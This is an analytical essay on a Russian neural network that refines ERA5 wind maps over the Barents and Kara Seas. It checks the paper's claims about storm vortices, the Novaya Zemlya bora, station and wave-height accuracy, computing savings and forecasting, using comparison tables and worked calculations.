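In the last case, two out of three vortices on the network's maps would have no counterpart in WRF, yet the totals would differ by less than 3%. ERA5's hit rate cannot exceed 53%, because it has only 15,193 tracks to match with WRF's 28,672. The network could therefore have a much higher hit rate than ERA5, but a user who wants to avoid false warnings might prefer ERA5 if most of its vortices were correct.

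Some matches would occur by chance. If the tracks lasted six hours on average, WRF's map would contain about 20 vortices at any time in 2023, and circles of 50 km radius around them would cover roughly 7% of the region. A vortex placed at random would have about a 7% chance of a match in any one hour, so a useful hit rate must be far higher.

The network's lower wind error suggests that at least some of the added vortices are in the right place. The network can probably learn where eddies form regularly, such as behind a particular mountain. However, although its maps have twice as many vortices as ERA5's, their structural similarity with WRF at 850 hPa is only slightly higher.

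It is also odd that the network has more tracks than WRF. Training on squared error smooths out vortices whose position the coarse map doesn't determine, so one would expect fewer. The loose criteria may explain this, because a blurred vortex that rotates only faintly adds as much to the total as a polar low.

The network also processes each hour separately, and nothing ensures that a vortex continues smoothly from one map to the next. If a vortex faded for an hour and then returned, the program might record it as two tracks. The average track length would help show whether this happened, but Rezvov and colleagues don't report it.

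### How strong the vortices are

For each track, the team took the highest median wind speed and the highest 95th-percentile wind speed that the vortex reached during its life. They compared how often each speed occurred in the three data sets, using histograms and quantile–quantile plots. A quantile–quantile plot pairs speeds of equal rank from two sets of tracks, each sorted from weakest to strongest. If the windiest tenth of the tracks exceeds 18 m/s in one set and 16 m/s in the other, the plot has a point at (18, 16). When the two distributions are the same, all the points lie on the diagonal.

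Over most of the range, the network's distribution was close to WRF's, unlike ERA5's. It departed from WRF's among the vortices with the strongest winds, but was still closer than ERA5's. The team presented these results as graphs and did not give the differences in metres per second.

Rezvov and colleagues consider this comparison more reliable than the point-by-point scores. A vortex 50 km out of place still contributes its correct wind speed. Like the totals, though, the comparison can't show whether individual storms match, because two sets with no storms in common can have identical wind distributions. The ERA5 comparison also mixes two effects. ERA5's distribution differs partly because its winds are too weak and partly because it has only half as many tracks, and so a different selection of vortices.

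The mismatch at the top of the range matters most for storm warnings, because polar lows are by definition the mesocyclones with the strongest winds. Training with squared error tends to weaken such extremes. With WRF as the standard, the evidence therefore supports Krinitskiy's June claim of realistic intensity for ordinary vortices, but less so for dangerous ones.

TASS went further in December, reporting that the network's vortices "almost completely coincided" with those in WRF. This is fair if it means that the vortices were similar in number and typical winds. But most readers would take it to mean that the same vortices appeared in the same places, which nobody has shown.

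### The mesocyclone of February 2022

To show an actual storm, Rezvov and colleagues chose a well-developed polar mesocyclone, about 600 km across, that crossed the Barents Sea on 14–15 February 2022. They found it in a 2023 article in *Russian Arctic* by Petrichenko and colleagues at a research centre of Russia's weather service. The text of Rezvov's paper dates its wind maps to 08:00 UTC on 14 February, but the caption and the slides give the 15th. The later date is almost certainly correct, because the slides also include a satellite image taken at 07:45 on the 15th.

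ERA5 already contained this storm, and the network kept it. The network reduced the area of strong wind off the coast of the Kola Peninsula, which shows that it does not simply strengthen the wind everywhere. It also changed the wind direction north-east of the peninsula. Both changes brought the map closer to WRF's. The network added a lot of detail over land too, including the Kola and Kanin peninsulas, Kolguyev Island and Novaya Zemlya.

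This case is an easy one, though, because a storm 600 km across is about 19 ERA5 cells wide, well above the smallest size that ERA5 can represent. It tests whether the network can improve the depiction of a storm that ERA5 already shows, not whether it can restore one that ERA5 missed. Petrichenko and colleagues present several other mesocyclones from 2022, and some may be small enough to test that.

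### The bora of 14–17 February

The bora that blew during and after the mesocyclone comes closer to a test of this kind. Koshkina and colleagues had already studied it with their automatic bora detector, which compares the wind on the two sides of Novaya Zemlya. The detector registers a bora when two conditions hold on the western side:

- over more than 30% of the area, the wind blows within 45° of the direction straight across the ridge;
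- the median wind is at least 30% stronger than over the Kara Sea to the east.

The conditions must hold for at least 24 hours, and the program merges two episodes if the gap between them is shorter than 36 hours. Because the second condition is a ratio rather than a fixed wind speed, the detector can work on both coarse and fine maps.

In WRF, the February bora began in the north of the archipelago and weakened as it spread south, a pattern Koshkina and colleagues describe as typical. In ERA5, the detector found it several days later, only in the south, and with weaker winds. The terrain explains much of this difference. The southern ridge is only 100–150 m high, so ERA5's smoothing hardly changes it, and the two data sets give bora winds of similar strength there. The northern mountains reach about 1.5 km, and ERA5 flattens them considerably, so its winds at the peak of a bora can be some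 15 m/s weaker than WRF's.

Between 2015 and 2023, the bora blew on an average of 98 days a year in WRF and 57 in ERA5. The maximum wind in an episode averaged 22.9 m/s in WRF and 14.8 m/s in ERA5. To reproduce WRF's bora, a network therefore has to strengthen the wind and add days of strong wind that ERA5 doesn't show.

The network seems to reproduce the storm in the map for 08:00 on 15 February. Rezvov and colleagues write that the bora stands out clearly in the network's wind, as it does in WRF's, over the islands and the coastal waters of the Barents Sea. On the Kara Sea side, the distribution of wind speeds also moved closer to WRF's. This is the best evidence that the network can add a storm, or at least most of one, and not just detail. I would also expect the network to do well with boras, since the ridge never moves and the seven training years contained well over a hundred of them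 in WRF.

One hourly map cannot show whether the network's bora starts on time or spreads from north to south. Running the detector on the network's output would answer both questions and give a hit rate for all of 2023. Gavrikov co-wrote both papers, so the team could easily run this test, but they have not reported doing so.

### The weather stations

All the comparisons so far use WRF as the standard. For the mesocyclone, Rezvov and colleagues also compared the surface wind speed with readings from two weather stations between 13 and 15 February. Karmakuly is on the western coast of Novaya Zemlya, which the bora hits, and Bugrino is further south, on low-lying Kolguyev Island. The slides, which Rezvov and Krinitskiy presented three days after the paper came out, include Bugrino but replace Karmakuly with Kanin Nos, a cape at the tip of the Kanin Peninsula.

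| | Karmakuly | Bugrino | Kanin Nos (slides only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5, RMSE (m/s) | 7.31 | 1.57 | **1.79** |
| WRF, RMSE (m/s) | 8.24 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| Network, RMSE (m/s) | **4.77** | **1.20** | 1.96 |
| ERA5, correlation | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| WRF, correlation | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Network, correlation | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The network's error was 35% lower than ERA5's at Karmakuly and 24% lower at Bugrino, but 9% higher at Kanin Nos. ERA5 does not take in wind readings from land stations, which weakens the team's point in the paper that the network did better even though ERA5 uses data from the stations.

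More surprisingly, the network had a lower error than WRF at all three stations, although it had learned all its detail from WRF. At Karmakuly the difference was large. The squared error can be split into parts that help to explain it:

RMSE² = b² + s² + s₀² − 2·r·s·s₀

Here b is the average difference between the calculated and measured wind, s and s₀ are their standard deviations, and r is their correlation, which measures how well they rise and fall together. At Karmakuly r was 0.80 for both WRF and the network, so the network was no better at timing the changes. Its advantage must come from b or s, meaning that its average wind or the size of its swings was closer to the measurements.

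The simplest explanation is that ERA5's wind at Karmakuly was too weak, WRF's was too strong, and the network's was in between. Suppose the measured wind was 20 m/s, ERA5 gave 13 and WRF gave 28. A network that moved ERA5 most of the way towards WRF, to 24 m/s, would be wrong by only 4 m/s, compared with 7 for ERA5 and 8 for WRF. If both had been too weak, a value between them would have been less accurate than the better of the two. The team doesn't report whether the winds were too strong or too weak, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the network did well at Karmakuly partly because it didn't fully copy WRF.

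At the other two stations, the network's correlation was higher than WRF's, which suggests a different reason, namely that the network smooths out WRF's unpredictable errors, such as a gust at the wrong hour. The network also starts from ERA5, which uses observations to stay close to the real large-scale weather, and adds the local effects that recur from storm to storm in WRF. Where those effects are realistic, the result can be better than either ERA5 or WRF alone.

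These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is very limited. Three days give at most 72 hourly readings per station, all from one weather situation, so they are closer to a single test than to 72. The team gives no margin of error for the station scores. The comparison also stops on 15 February, two days before the bora ended. The team added the number of stations and the dates to the draft only after the second reviewer asked for them. By contrast, Myslenkov and Platonov had 14 stations and about four months of readings.

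The storm also falls in the validation year, but the choice of stations is a bigger concern. Karmakuly appears only in the paper and Kanin Nos only in the slides, and neither source explains why. The paper says the network beats ERA5, which is true at both of its stations but not at Kanin Nos. Even at Karmakuly, where the improvement was greatest, the remaining error of 4.77 m/s is large enough for a strong breeze to be mistaken for a gale.

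Coastal stations also provide little information about wind over the open sea, where polar lows are strongest. Satellites can measure wind there with scatterometers, radars that detect how rough the wind has made the water. The team could check the network's winds against this kind of data, which Golikov and colleagues, including Krinitskiy and Gavrikov, proposed using to correct weather models.

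## Do the finer winds give better wave heights?

Wave measurements provide an indirect check on the wind over open water, where there are no weather stations. Rezvov and colleagues ran one wave model with winds from ERA5, WRF and the network in turn, and compared the results with measurements from two instruments in the sea. The network's winds gave more accurate wave heights than ERA5's at one instrument and less accurate ones at the other.

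### How a wave model turns wind into waves

Significant wave height is the average height of the highest third of waves. Forecasts for ships usually give this figure, although the largest single wave in a storm can be nearly twice as high.

The team used WAVEWATCH III, a model from the American weather service. It does not follow individual waves. At each point of its grid, it records how much energy the waves of each frequency and direction carry. Myslenkov and Platonov, who used the same model for the Kara Sea, divided the waves into 36 directions and 36 frequencies, with periods from about 1 to 33 seconds. Each point therefore held 1,296 numbers. For every one of them, the model solves a balance:

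change in N = inflow − outflow + (S_in + S_nl + S_ds) / σ

N is the wave energy divided by the frequency σ. Inflow and outflow are waves travelling between neighbouring points. S_in is the energy the wind supplies, S_nl is the energy that waves of different lengths exchange, and S_ds, which is negative, is the energy lost when waves break. Friction with the seabed removes more energy in shallow water, and sea ice weakens or blocks the waves. Adding up the energy over all frequencies and directions gives m₀, the variance of the sea surface height, and from it the significant wave height:

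H = 4 × √m₀

If the standard deviation of the surface height is 0.5 m, H is 2 m.

A persistent error in wind speed can cause a larger percentage error in wave height. By a standard approximation, a wind of speed U that blows long enough over a large enough sea raises waves to a height of 0.24 × U² / g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. For a wind of 15 m/s, this gives 5.5 m. If a weather model makes that wind 10% too weak, at 13.5 m/s, the calculated height is 4.5 m, which is 19% too low.

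But a 15 m/s wind needs roughly 500 km of open water to raise waves that high. Over shorter distances, wave height is roughly proportional to the wind speed itself. After 100 km, a 15 m/s wind raises waves of about 2.4 m and a 13.5 m/s wind raises waves of about 2.2 m, so a 10% error in wind speed gives an error of about 10% in wave height. Most polar mesocyclones are too small for waves to reach their full height, unless the storm moves along with its waves and keeps adding energy to them.

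Small, misplaced gusts affect waves less. A wave gains energy from the wind along its whole path, so winds that are too strong in one place and too weak in another partly cancel out. Myslenkov and Platonov write that the total wind energy over areas about 50–100 km across matters most for waves. A finer wind map can therefore contain many more gusts and vortices without changing the waves much.

### Two instruments in autumn 2020

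Both instruments were acoustic Doppler current profilers (ADCPs), which send out sound pulses and measure the water's motion from the echoes. They recorded the waves every 10 minutes. ADCP1 ran from 18 October to 11 December 2020 and ADCP2 from 18 to 31 October. A map in the paper shows their positions, but the text gives no place names, coordinates or water depths. ADCPs usually measure waves from the seabed in fairly shallow water.

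The wave model ran on the 6 km grid of the finer winds, and ERA5's winds were interpolated to that grid. Only the wind source differed between the three runs. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A negative bias means the calculated waves were too low on average.

| Significant wave height | ADCP1, about eight weeks | ADCP2, two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5, RMSE (m) | 0.465 (0.458 to 0.472) | **0.272** (0.249 to 0.293) |
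| WRF, RMSE (m) | **0.399** (0.393 to 0.406) | 0.319 (0.291 to 0.348) |
| Network, RMSE (m) | 0.417 (0.410 to 0.424) | 0.311 (0.286 to 0.334) |
| ERA5, bias (m) | −0.361 (−0.368 to −0.354) | **−0.176** (−0.198 to −0.152) |
| WRF, bias (m) | **−0.268** (−0.274 to −0.262) | −0.198 (−0.227 to −0.170) |
| Network, bias (m) | −0.298 (−0.305 to −0.292) | −0.203 (−0.231 to −0.176) |
| ERA5, correlation | 0.877 (0.871 to 0.882) | **0.835** (0.798 to 0.866) |
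| WRF, correlation | 0.879 (0.874 to 0.884) | 0.792 (0.747 to 0.830) |
| Network, correlation | **0.882** (0.877 to 0.887) | 0.816 (0.775 to 0.850) |

At ADCP1, the wave-height RMSE was 10% lower with the network's winds than with ERA5's, and 14% lower with WRF's. At ADCP2, it was 14% higher with the network's winds than with ERA5's, and 17% higher with WRF's. The network's RMSE lies between the other two at both sites, as one would expect, because the network starts from ERA5's winds and moves them most of the way towards WRF's.

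The gain at ADCP1 comes almost entirely from the bias. Taking the bias out of the RMSE leaves the random part of the error:

random error = √(RMSE² − bias²)

| Random error, m | ADCP1 | ADCP2 |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 0.293 | 0.207 |
| WRF | 0.296 | 0.250 |
| Network | 0.292 | 0.236 |

At ADCP1 the three runs are practically equal. The finer winds raised the average wave height, which had been too low, but the runs that used them did not track changes in wave height any better. Adding 9 cm to every wave height from the ERA5 run would have lowered its RMSE to 0.399 m, the same as WRF's. At ADCP2 the finer winds increased the random error and slightly worsened the bias.

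It is unclear why the results differ between the two instruments. The cause may be their locations or the weather during those two weeks. ADCP1 was also recording from 18 to 31 October, so a separate score for that fortnight would help distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. Another possibility is that ERA5 represented the large weather systems more accurately at the time than the GFS analyses that WRF followed.

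The confidence intervals for ADCP1 are much too narrow. Their width implies about 6,800 independent measurements, but the period has only some 1,320 hours and the wave model produced one value an hour. The team seems to have counted the 10-minute readings separately, although the sea changes little in 10 minutes. The intervals for ADCP2 imply about 310 independent measurements, close to the 336 hours in two weeks. Even hourly values are not independent, because a storm sea lasts for many hours. However, all three runs share the same wave model and nearly the same weather, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. This makes the differences between runs more certain than the separate intervals suggest.

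### Why all the waves were too low

Every run underestimated the waves at both instruments, by 18 to 36 cm on average. Weak winds may be part of the reason, but there are at least two others.

One is swell, long waves that have travelled far from the storm that raised them. The wave model covered only the region of the wind maps, so swell from the Norwegian Sea and the Atlantic would have to enter across its edges. Rezvov and colleagues do not mention supplying any swell there. Myslenkov and Platonov avoided the problem by extending their wave grid over the whole North Atlantic. If the 2020 runs lacked this swell, more accurate local winds could not have properly replaced it, but winds that were too strong could have compensated for the missing swell and improved the score.

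The other possible reason is tuning. A wave model needs a setting for how strongly wind of a given speed drags on the water, and the best setting depends on where the winds come from. In *WAVEWATCH III-WRF high-resolution wind wave hindcast in the North Atlantic*, researchers at the Shirshov Institute rescaled this drag to suit WRF winds on a 14 km grid. The 2025 paper does not report whether the team made a similar adjustment. This matters for ADCP1, where the runs differed mainly in their bias. A stronger drag would have raised the waves in all three runs, and tuning it separately for each wind source might have removed ERA5's disadvantage.

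### What the 5% figure means

Rezvov and colleagues write that the network's winds and WRF's gave comparable wave heights, with RMSEs that differed by no more than 5%. The 5% limit is correct, since the network's RMSE was 4.5% higher at ADCP1 and 2.5% lower at ADCP2. But similar RMSEs don't show that the two runs produced similar waves, because the runs could be wrong at different times.

The network's training years included 2020, so this also doesn't test it on unseen weather, and it might match WRF less closely in another year.

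The measurements do not support TASS's June report that the network is particularly good with wave heights. The network can replace WRF in this wave model with little change in accuracy, at least for 2020, but the measurements show no general gain over ERA5. The paper gives no separate score for high waves, and its RMSE over several weeks mixes storms with ordinary days. It also gives no average wave height, so readers cannot judge how serious an error of 0.4 m is.

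The table of wave results in Rezvov and Krinitskiy's July 2025 slides includes only ADCP1, where the finer winds improved the results. It omits the instrument where the finer winds made them less accurate.

The experiment also leaves out a comparison with ERA5's own wave heights, which ECMWF calculates with a global wave model and corrects using satellite measurements. Anyone who needs past wave heights can download these without running a wave model. They would be a tougher baseline than a regional run on ERA5's winds.

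### Evidence from other seas

Myslenkov and Platonov carried out a broader version of this test in the Kara Sea. They ran WAVEWATCH III for September and October 2012 with eight sets of winds from the regional model COSMO-CLM and compared the waves with about 7,500 measurements from the CryoSat satellite. In half of the runs, spectral nudging kept the large weather systems close to the reanalysis.

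| Grid spacing of the winds | Wave-height RMSE with nudging, m | Without nudging, m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 km | 0.418 | 0.541 |
| 3 km | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 10 km | 0.405 | 0.618 |
| 12 km | 0.414 | 0.555 |

Reducing the spacing from 10 to 3 km did not change the error in the nudged runs, whereas nudging itself lowered the error by 23–34%. Accurately simulating the large storms evidently mattered far more for waves at sea than adding detail to them.

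This result applies mainly to open water. The researchers left out satellite measurements within 12 km of the coast or the ice edge, where such measurements are unreliable, and the wave model's grid spacing was 10 km in the open sea. Under these conditions, any advantage from finer winds was unlikely to show up. The study also didn't run the wave model with ERA5 winds. The closest comparison is with the group's earlier work using the global reanalysis CFSR, in which the wave-height error was about 0.31–0.39 m, slightly lower than in any of the regional runs. The two sets of measurements differ, so the gap may not mean much.

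A European project that used AI to improve the winds had more success, though the gain was small. García-León, García-Valdecasas and colleagues corrected ECMWF's forecast winds around the Iberian Peninsula, France and the British Isles (*Enhancing coastal winds and surface ocean currents with deep learning*, 2025). They trained a generative adversarial network on wind maps from satellite radar, and a second kind of network on coastal radar measurements of surface currents. They then fed the corrected winds and currents into a regional wave model. Their networks learned from observations, whereas the Moscow network learned from a simulation.

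The corrected winds were about 35% closer to the radar winds than ECMWF's were, but in the north-east Atlantic the bias in wave height fell by only about 10% and the RMSE by about 5%. This is partly because radar winds are themselves imperfect. Off Galicia, in north-western Spain, their RMSE was 1.49 m/s, compared with 1.93 m/s for ECMWF's winds, so copying them perfectly would have reduced the wind error there by 23%. Much of the wave energy on that coast also arrives as swell from distant Atlantic storms, and correcting the local wind can't improve the forecast of that swell.

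The effect was larger in one storm, Arwen, which brought 6.5 m waves to Galicia in November 2021. The corrected winds and currents changed the calculated wave height by close to 0.5 m, in the right direction. García-León and colleagues call their results for extreme events preliminary. They also chose a test period in which their regular wave forecasts were unusually poor, which left more room for improvement.

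Myslenkov and Platonov recommend winds from a global reanalysis for the open sea and winds from a finer regional model near coasts, where the terrain alters the flow. The finer winds may well improve wave heights for the Novaya Zemlya bora. The bora blows from the land, so its waves have little room to grow near the shore, but its wind speeds differ greatly between the data sets. If the average peak winds of a bora episode (14.8 m/s in ERA5 and 22.9 m/s in WRF) held steady for 50 km out to sea, the approximation for short distances would give waves of about 1.7 m with ERA5 and 2.6 m with WRF.

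## How much computing does it save?

In the wave model, the network's winds did about as well as WRF's. Its main advantage is that it needs far less computing. Rezvov and colleagues measured a factor of 60, which fairly describes the difference in the time each program takes to produce a year of maps. But the network needed a WRF simulation to learn from. If the time spent on that simulation is included, the network starts to save time only after producing about 11 more years of maps.

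### The timings

The team trained the network on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Training took 150 passes through the data at an average of 6.5 minutes each, or 16.25 hours in total, which the team rounds up to 17. The trained network processed all of 2015–2023 in an hour and a half.

The team ran WRF on the Shirshov Institute's computers with different numbers of processor cores, and the speed stopped rising at 256. Each core calculates one patch of the map and exchanges values with its neighbours at every time step, so when the patches become very small, the exchange takes up most of the time saved by adding cores. With 256 cores, WRF took 100 seconds to simulate one day.

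| | Network | WRF |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | GPU, model not given | 256 processor cores |
| Training | 16–17 hours | none |
| One hourly map | 0.07 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| One year | 10 minutes | 10.1 hours |
| Nine years | 1.5 hours | 91 hours |

The network itself may be faster than this. If each training pass covered all 61,368 hourly pairs, the GPU handled about 157 maps a second in training but only 15 a second afterwards, even though training requires more calculation per map. Most of the hour and a half therefore probably went on reading, interpolating and saving data. Such overheads are common. *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) reports that a publicly released version of CorrDiff, NVIDIA's downscaling system, took about 5.8 seconds to generate a map, but about 17 seconds per case when loading the model and preparing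 the ERA5 data were included.

### Fifty times or sixty?

The paper gives the speed-up as 60 times in its results section, 50 in its Russian abstract and "more than 50" in its conclusion. The difference may come from a revision during peer review. In *Рецензия № 2*, dated 23 June 2025, the second reviewer objected that the timing comparison was incorrect because the authors had not said what computers they used. The reviewer added that a speed-up of 50 times depends on how much hardware each method has. Two days later the authors replied with a new passage containing the 6.5 minutes, the 256 cores, the 100 seconds and the factor of 60. They seem to have left the older figure of 50 in the abstract.

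The English abstract mistakenly says that the network "outperforms bilinear interpolation by 50 times in terms of speed". The network can't be faster than interpolation, because interpolating ERA5 is the first step in preparing its input. The Russian text compares the network with the high-resolution simulation but refers to the simulation by a pronoun, which the translator probably took to mean interpolation, mentioned in the sentence before.

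The authors answered only part of the objection. They gave the number of WRF cores but not the type of processor or the model of GPU, and GPUs differ a lot in speed. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes HiRO-ACEv2, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that imitates a global weather model with a 3 km grid. It refines a year of coarse maps for one region in 12 minutes on one recent GPU and 30 on another. With a GPU 2.5 times slower or faster than the one used in Moscow, the factor of 60 would become 24 or 150.

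The choice between measuring time and measuring energy can matter even more. HiRO-ACEv2 produces a year of global maps about 33 times faster than the physical model but uses about 0.3% of the energy, a more than 300-fold saving. The physical model ran on 27,648 processor cores and the AI system on eight GPUs. In the Arctic comparison, 256 cores probably draw more power than the GPU, so the energy saving may also be more than 60-fold. The team did not report energy use or cost.

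WRF also produces much more in its 10 hours than the network does, because it calculates wind, temperature, moisture and cloud at many heights. The network produces seven two-dimensional maps, and the version the team preferred is reliable only for the four that show wind. Someone who needs snowfall or visibility still has to run WRF. The comparison is fair for a user who wants only the wind, because WRF cannot calculate surface wind without calculating the other variables too.

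### Why speed claims are often too high

A physical model can also run faster if its users accept less accuracy. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) therefore expect studies of fluid flow to compare machine learning with a physical method at equal accuracy or equal running time. They also expect the physical method to be an efficient one. They found 76 articles that claimed machine learning had beaten a standard method, and 60 of them (79%) broke at least one of these two rules.

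They then repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger standard methods. In seven, the standard method did better. The Fourier neural operator, a well-known network, kept its advantage, but it shrank from a factor of 1,000 to 7, even though the network ran on a GPU and the standard method on a laptop's ordinary processor.

Negative results were also rare. In a sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones.

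McGreivy and Hakim invited the researchers whose articles they had reviewed to respond. Of the 15 who replied, seven agreed and six disagreed, and the replies led McGreivy and Hakim to change several of their verdicts. McGreivy describes the wider debate in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*. Lorena Barba of George Washington University saw the findings as solid evidence of hype. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulations, argued that AI may do better on complex industrial problems. Stephan Hoyer of Google Research said the paper summed up why he had moved from this field to weather and climate, where AI seemed more promising.

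A neural network can still be faster than a conventional solver when the comparison is made fairer. A group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) admitted that it had first compared its network for airflow around wings with an unnecessarily precise solver. After the group lowered the solver's precision, the network was still 9.5 times faster on the same kind of processor, and roughly ten times faster again on a GPU.

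McGreivy and Hakim left weather and climate out of their review, so the 79% can't be applied to the Arctic network. The equal-accuracy rule can. Rezvov and colleagues compared their network with the 6 km simulation that supplied its training data, which the network reproduces only approximately. A coarser WRF run would also reproduce it approximately, at a much lower cost. Doubling the grid spacing to 12 km leaves a quarter of the points and allows time steps twice as long, so the work falls to about an eighth:

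| WRF grid spacing | Hours per simulated year | Network's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km (measured) | 10.1 | 60 |
| 12 km (estimated) | 1.3 | 8 |
| 18 km (estimated) | 0.4 | 2 |

These estimates optimistically assume that WRF uses its cores equally well on a smaller grid. The fair ratio would be about 8 or less if a 12 km run matched the 6 km winds as closely as the network does, and between 8 and 60 if it matched them less closely. The team did not test this. A coarser model may be enough for waves, at least. In Myslenkov and Platonov's Kara Sea experiments, winds on a 10 km grid gave wave heights as accurate as winds on a 3 km grid.

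### When the network pays for itself

McGreivy and Hakim also recommend reporting how many times a network must be used before it has saved more computing than it cost. For the Arctic network, the calculation is

N = (D + T) / (w − n)

where D is the time needed to produce the training data, T the training time, w the time WRF takes for a year of maps and n the time the network takes. The nine WRF years took about 91 hours and training took 17, so

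N = (91 + 17) / (10.1 − 0.17) ≈ 11 years

The network must therefore produce about 11 more years of maps that WRF would otherwise have to calculate. This figure is only illustrative, because it assumes that an hour on 256 cores is equivalent to an hour on a GPU and that a network map is as useful as a WRF map.

Rezvov and colleagues made a more favourable calculation. They added the 17 hours of training to the 1.5 hours the network took to produce maps for 2015–2023, and concluded that it was still more than four times faster than WRF (91 hours divided by 18.5 is 4.9). This leaves out the WRF simulation of those same nine years, which had to be run before the network could be trained. With that simulation included, producing the maps with the network took about 110 hours, 20% longer than with WRF alone.

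Even if the Arctic network produced its maps instantly, the break-even point N would fall only from 10.9 to 10.7 years. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network trained on simulations must replace more simulations than it learned from before it saves any computing, provided each training simulation took at least as much computing as each one the network replaces. For the Arctic network, this minimum is nine years.

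In the first paper on the Fourier neural operator, the network solved each flow problem 440 times faster than the standard method. But the researchers needed 30,000 solutions, and preparing the data and training the network took about 12 hours. The standard method would have taken just over 18 hours for the whole job, so using the network was only about 1.5 times faster overall.

The saving depends heavily on which computing time you count. Rezvov and colleagues trained three versions of the network to choose one, and the two rejected versions also took computing time. But the WRF maps have other uses, such as the study of the bora by Koshkina and colleagues. If the team would have run WRF anyway, the network only has to save as much computing time as its training took to break even.

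| Costs to recover | Hours | Break-even, further years |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 17 | 1.7 |
| Three training runs | 51 | 5 |
| Nine WRF years and one training run | 108 | 11 |
| Nine WRF years and three training runs | 142 | 14 |

The lower figures apply to the Moscow team because it already has the simulation. Huang and colleagues consider existing data the best case for this kind of network. *HiRO-ACE* (2025), the first version of HiRO-ACEv2, describes a similar situation. Its ten-year physical simulation used more than 800 gigajoules of energy, and training the networks used only about 1% of that, but the paper notes that the simulation has many other scientific applications.

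Comparing a network with a coarser model can also raise its break-even point, the number of runs it must replace to save as much computing as it took to create. *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport* (2026) tested a network that imitates a program for calculating how radiation spreads through materials. In one of the two test problems, the network broke even after replacing 781 runs of the high-resolution program, but it had to replace about 15,300 runs of the low-resolution one.

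### Which jobs are large enough

The saving is clearest for the history of Arctic storms. ERA5 begins in 1940, and refining all 84 years to 2023 with WRF would take about 35 days on the 256 cores. Running WRF on only nine of those years, training the network and using it for the other 75 would take about five days in total. That is a sevenfold saving, which is substantial but well short of 60-fold. The saving would be useful only if the relationship the network learned from 2015–2021 also held in earlier decades, when there was more sea ice, and the team has not tested this.

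The network saves much more time on large ensembles, which are many simulations of the same period with slightly different conditions. Fifty versions of a 30-year climate simulation contain 1,500 years of weather. WRF would need about 21 months to simulate them, and the network would need about 15 days, including all its set-up time. The coarse maps would then come from a climate model instead of ERA5, so the team might have to retrain the network. HiRO-ACEv2's downscaling network, for example, works only with coarse maps from the emulator built for it and cannot refine ERA5.

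Adding a diffusion model would give users a range of possible winds, but it could take much more computing to train. According to *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport*, CorrDiff's training for Taiwan took about 21,500 GPU-hours. By the same rough estimate, that much training would push the Arctic break-even point beyond 2,000 years of maps. Training need not take that much computing, though, because the system presented in the same paper trained in about 12 hours on one GPU.

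Building a network is not worthwhile for smaller jobs. A survey of wind-farm sites in the Barents Sea could use the nine years of WRF maps that already exist. For a similar survey of the Laptev Sea, a network would have to be trained on a new WRF simulation, and if nine years of winds were enough for the survey, that simulation would already provide them.

WRF is already fast for a single storm. It would take about five minutes on 256 cores to simulate the three days of February 2022 that the team compared with weather stations. The network would take about five seconds, and the difference matters mainly to someone who has a GPU but no access to a computing cluster.

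## Can the network forecast a storm?

The network cannot forecast a storm by itself. Rezvov and colleagues give it ERA5's maps for one hour, and it produces a more detailed wind map for that same hour. A forecast would also need a second model to calculate how the weather develops over the following hours or days. The two could work together, but nobody has published a test of this network with such a model.

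### Detail for an hour that has passed

Downscaling and forecasting are different calculations:

downscaling: fine map at time t = D(coarse map at time t)

forecasting: coarse map at time t + 24 hours = F(coarse map at time t)

D is a program such as the MIPT network, and F is a weather model. No part of D calculates future weather from current weather.

ERA5 also arrives too late for a warning. ECMWF releases a preliminary version about five days after the event and the final version two to three months later. The preliminary data for the storm map of 15 February 2022 would have arrived around 20 February, three days after the bora ended.

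The network processes each hour separately, so it cannot predict movement, although TASS reported in June that it was particularly good at "predicting movement of squall winds". If a squall moves from one of the network's maps to the next, that is because the weather moved in the ERA5 maps.

The paper's wording may have encouraged the misunderstanding. Rezvov and colleagues say their WRF set-up calculates a forecast for the Arctic, and they call the wave comparison a "prognostic experiment", although both dealt with past weather. In their conclusion, they describe the network more exactly, as a tool for increasing the spatial resolution of Arctic weather data.

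### How it could become part of a forecast

A forecasting system would join the two calculations:

fine map at time t + 24 hours = D(F(coarse map at time t))

All of the lead time in a forecast would come from a global weather model. A global weather centre would combine the latest observations into a map of the present weather and run its model forward. For each future hour, the user would then extract the network's seven input fields over the Barents and Kara Seas, interpolate them to the 6 km grid and rescale them as the team did with ERA5, and the network would add its correction.

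Waiting for the global forecast would take far longer than running the network, which needs only seconds. According to a verification report by the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway, 2026), ECMWF's global forecasts become available about five hours later than those from the institute's own models. Five hours is a large part of the warning time for a storm that forecasters can predict only 12 hours ahead.

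Mikhailov, Meshchaninov and colleagues (2024) tried a similar combination for the Moscow region in *Accelerating regional weather forecasting by super-resolution and data-driven methods*. They ran WRF on a coarse grid and used machine learning to add the detail. After comparing the results with full WRF forecasts, ERA5 and local weather stations, they concluded that the method could speed up a forecast and make it more realistic in some respects. Their coarse and fine maps came from the same model, so they avoided the disagreement between ERA5 and GFS that complicates the Arctic network's training. But the Moscow region has no polar lows or mountain ridge, so their results may not carry over to the Arctic.

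Polar lows are harder to forecast because they form so quickly that the storm usually does not exist yet when a 24-hour forecast starts. The global model has to create it from general conditions, such as cold air flowing off the ice and a patch of very cold air higher up. If the model fails, the network receives a map with no storm and probably adds little more than a few weak eddies. In the ERA5 tests, by contrast, observations made during a storm had helped put at least its larger features into the input.

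### A sharp storm in the wrong place

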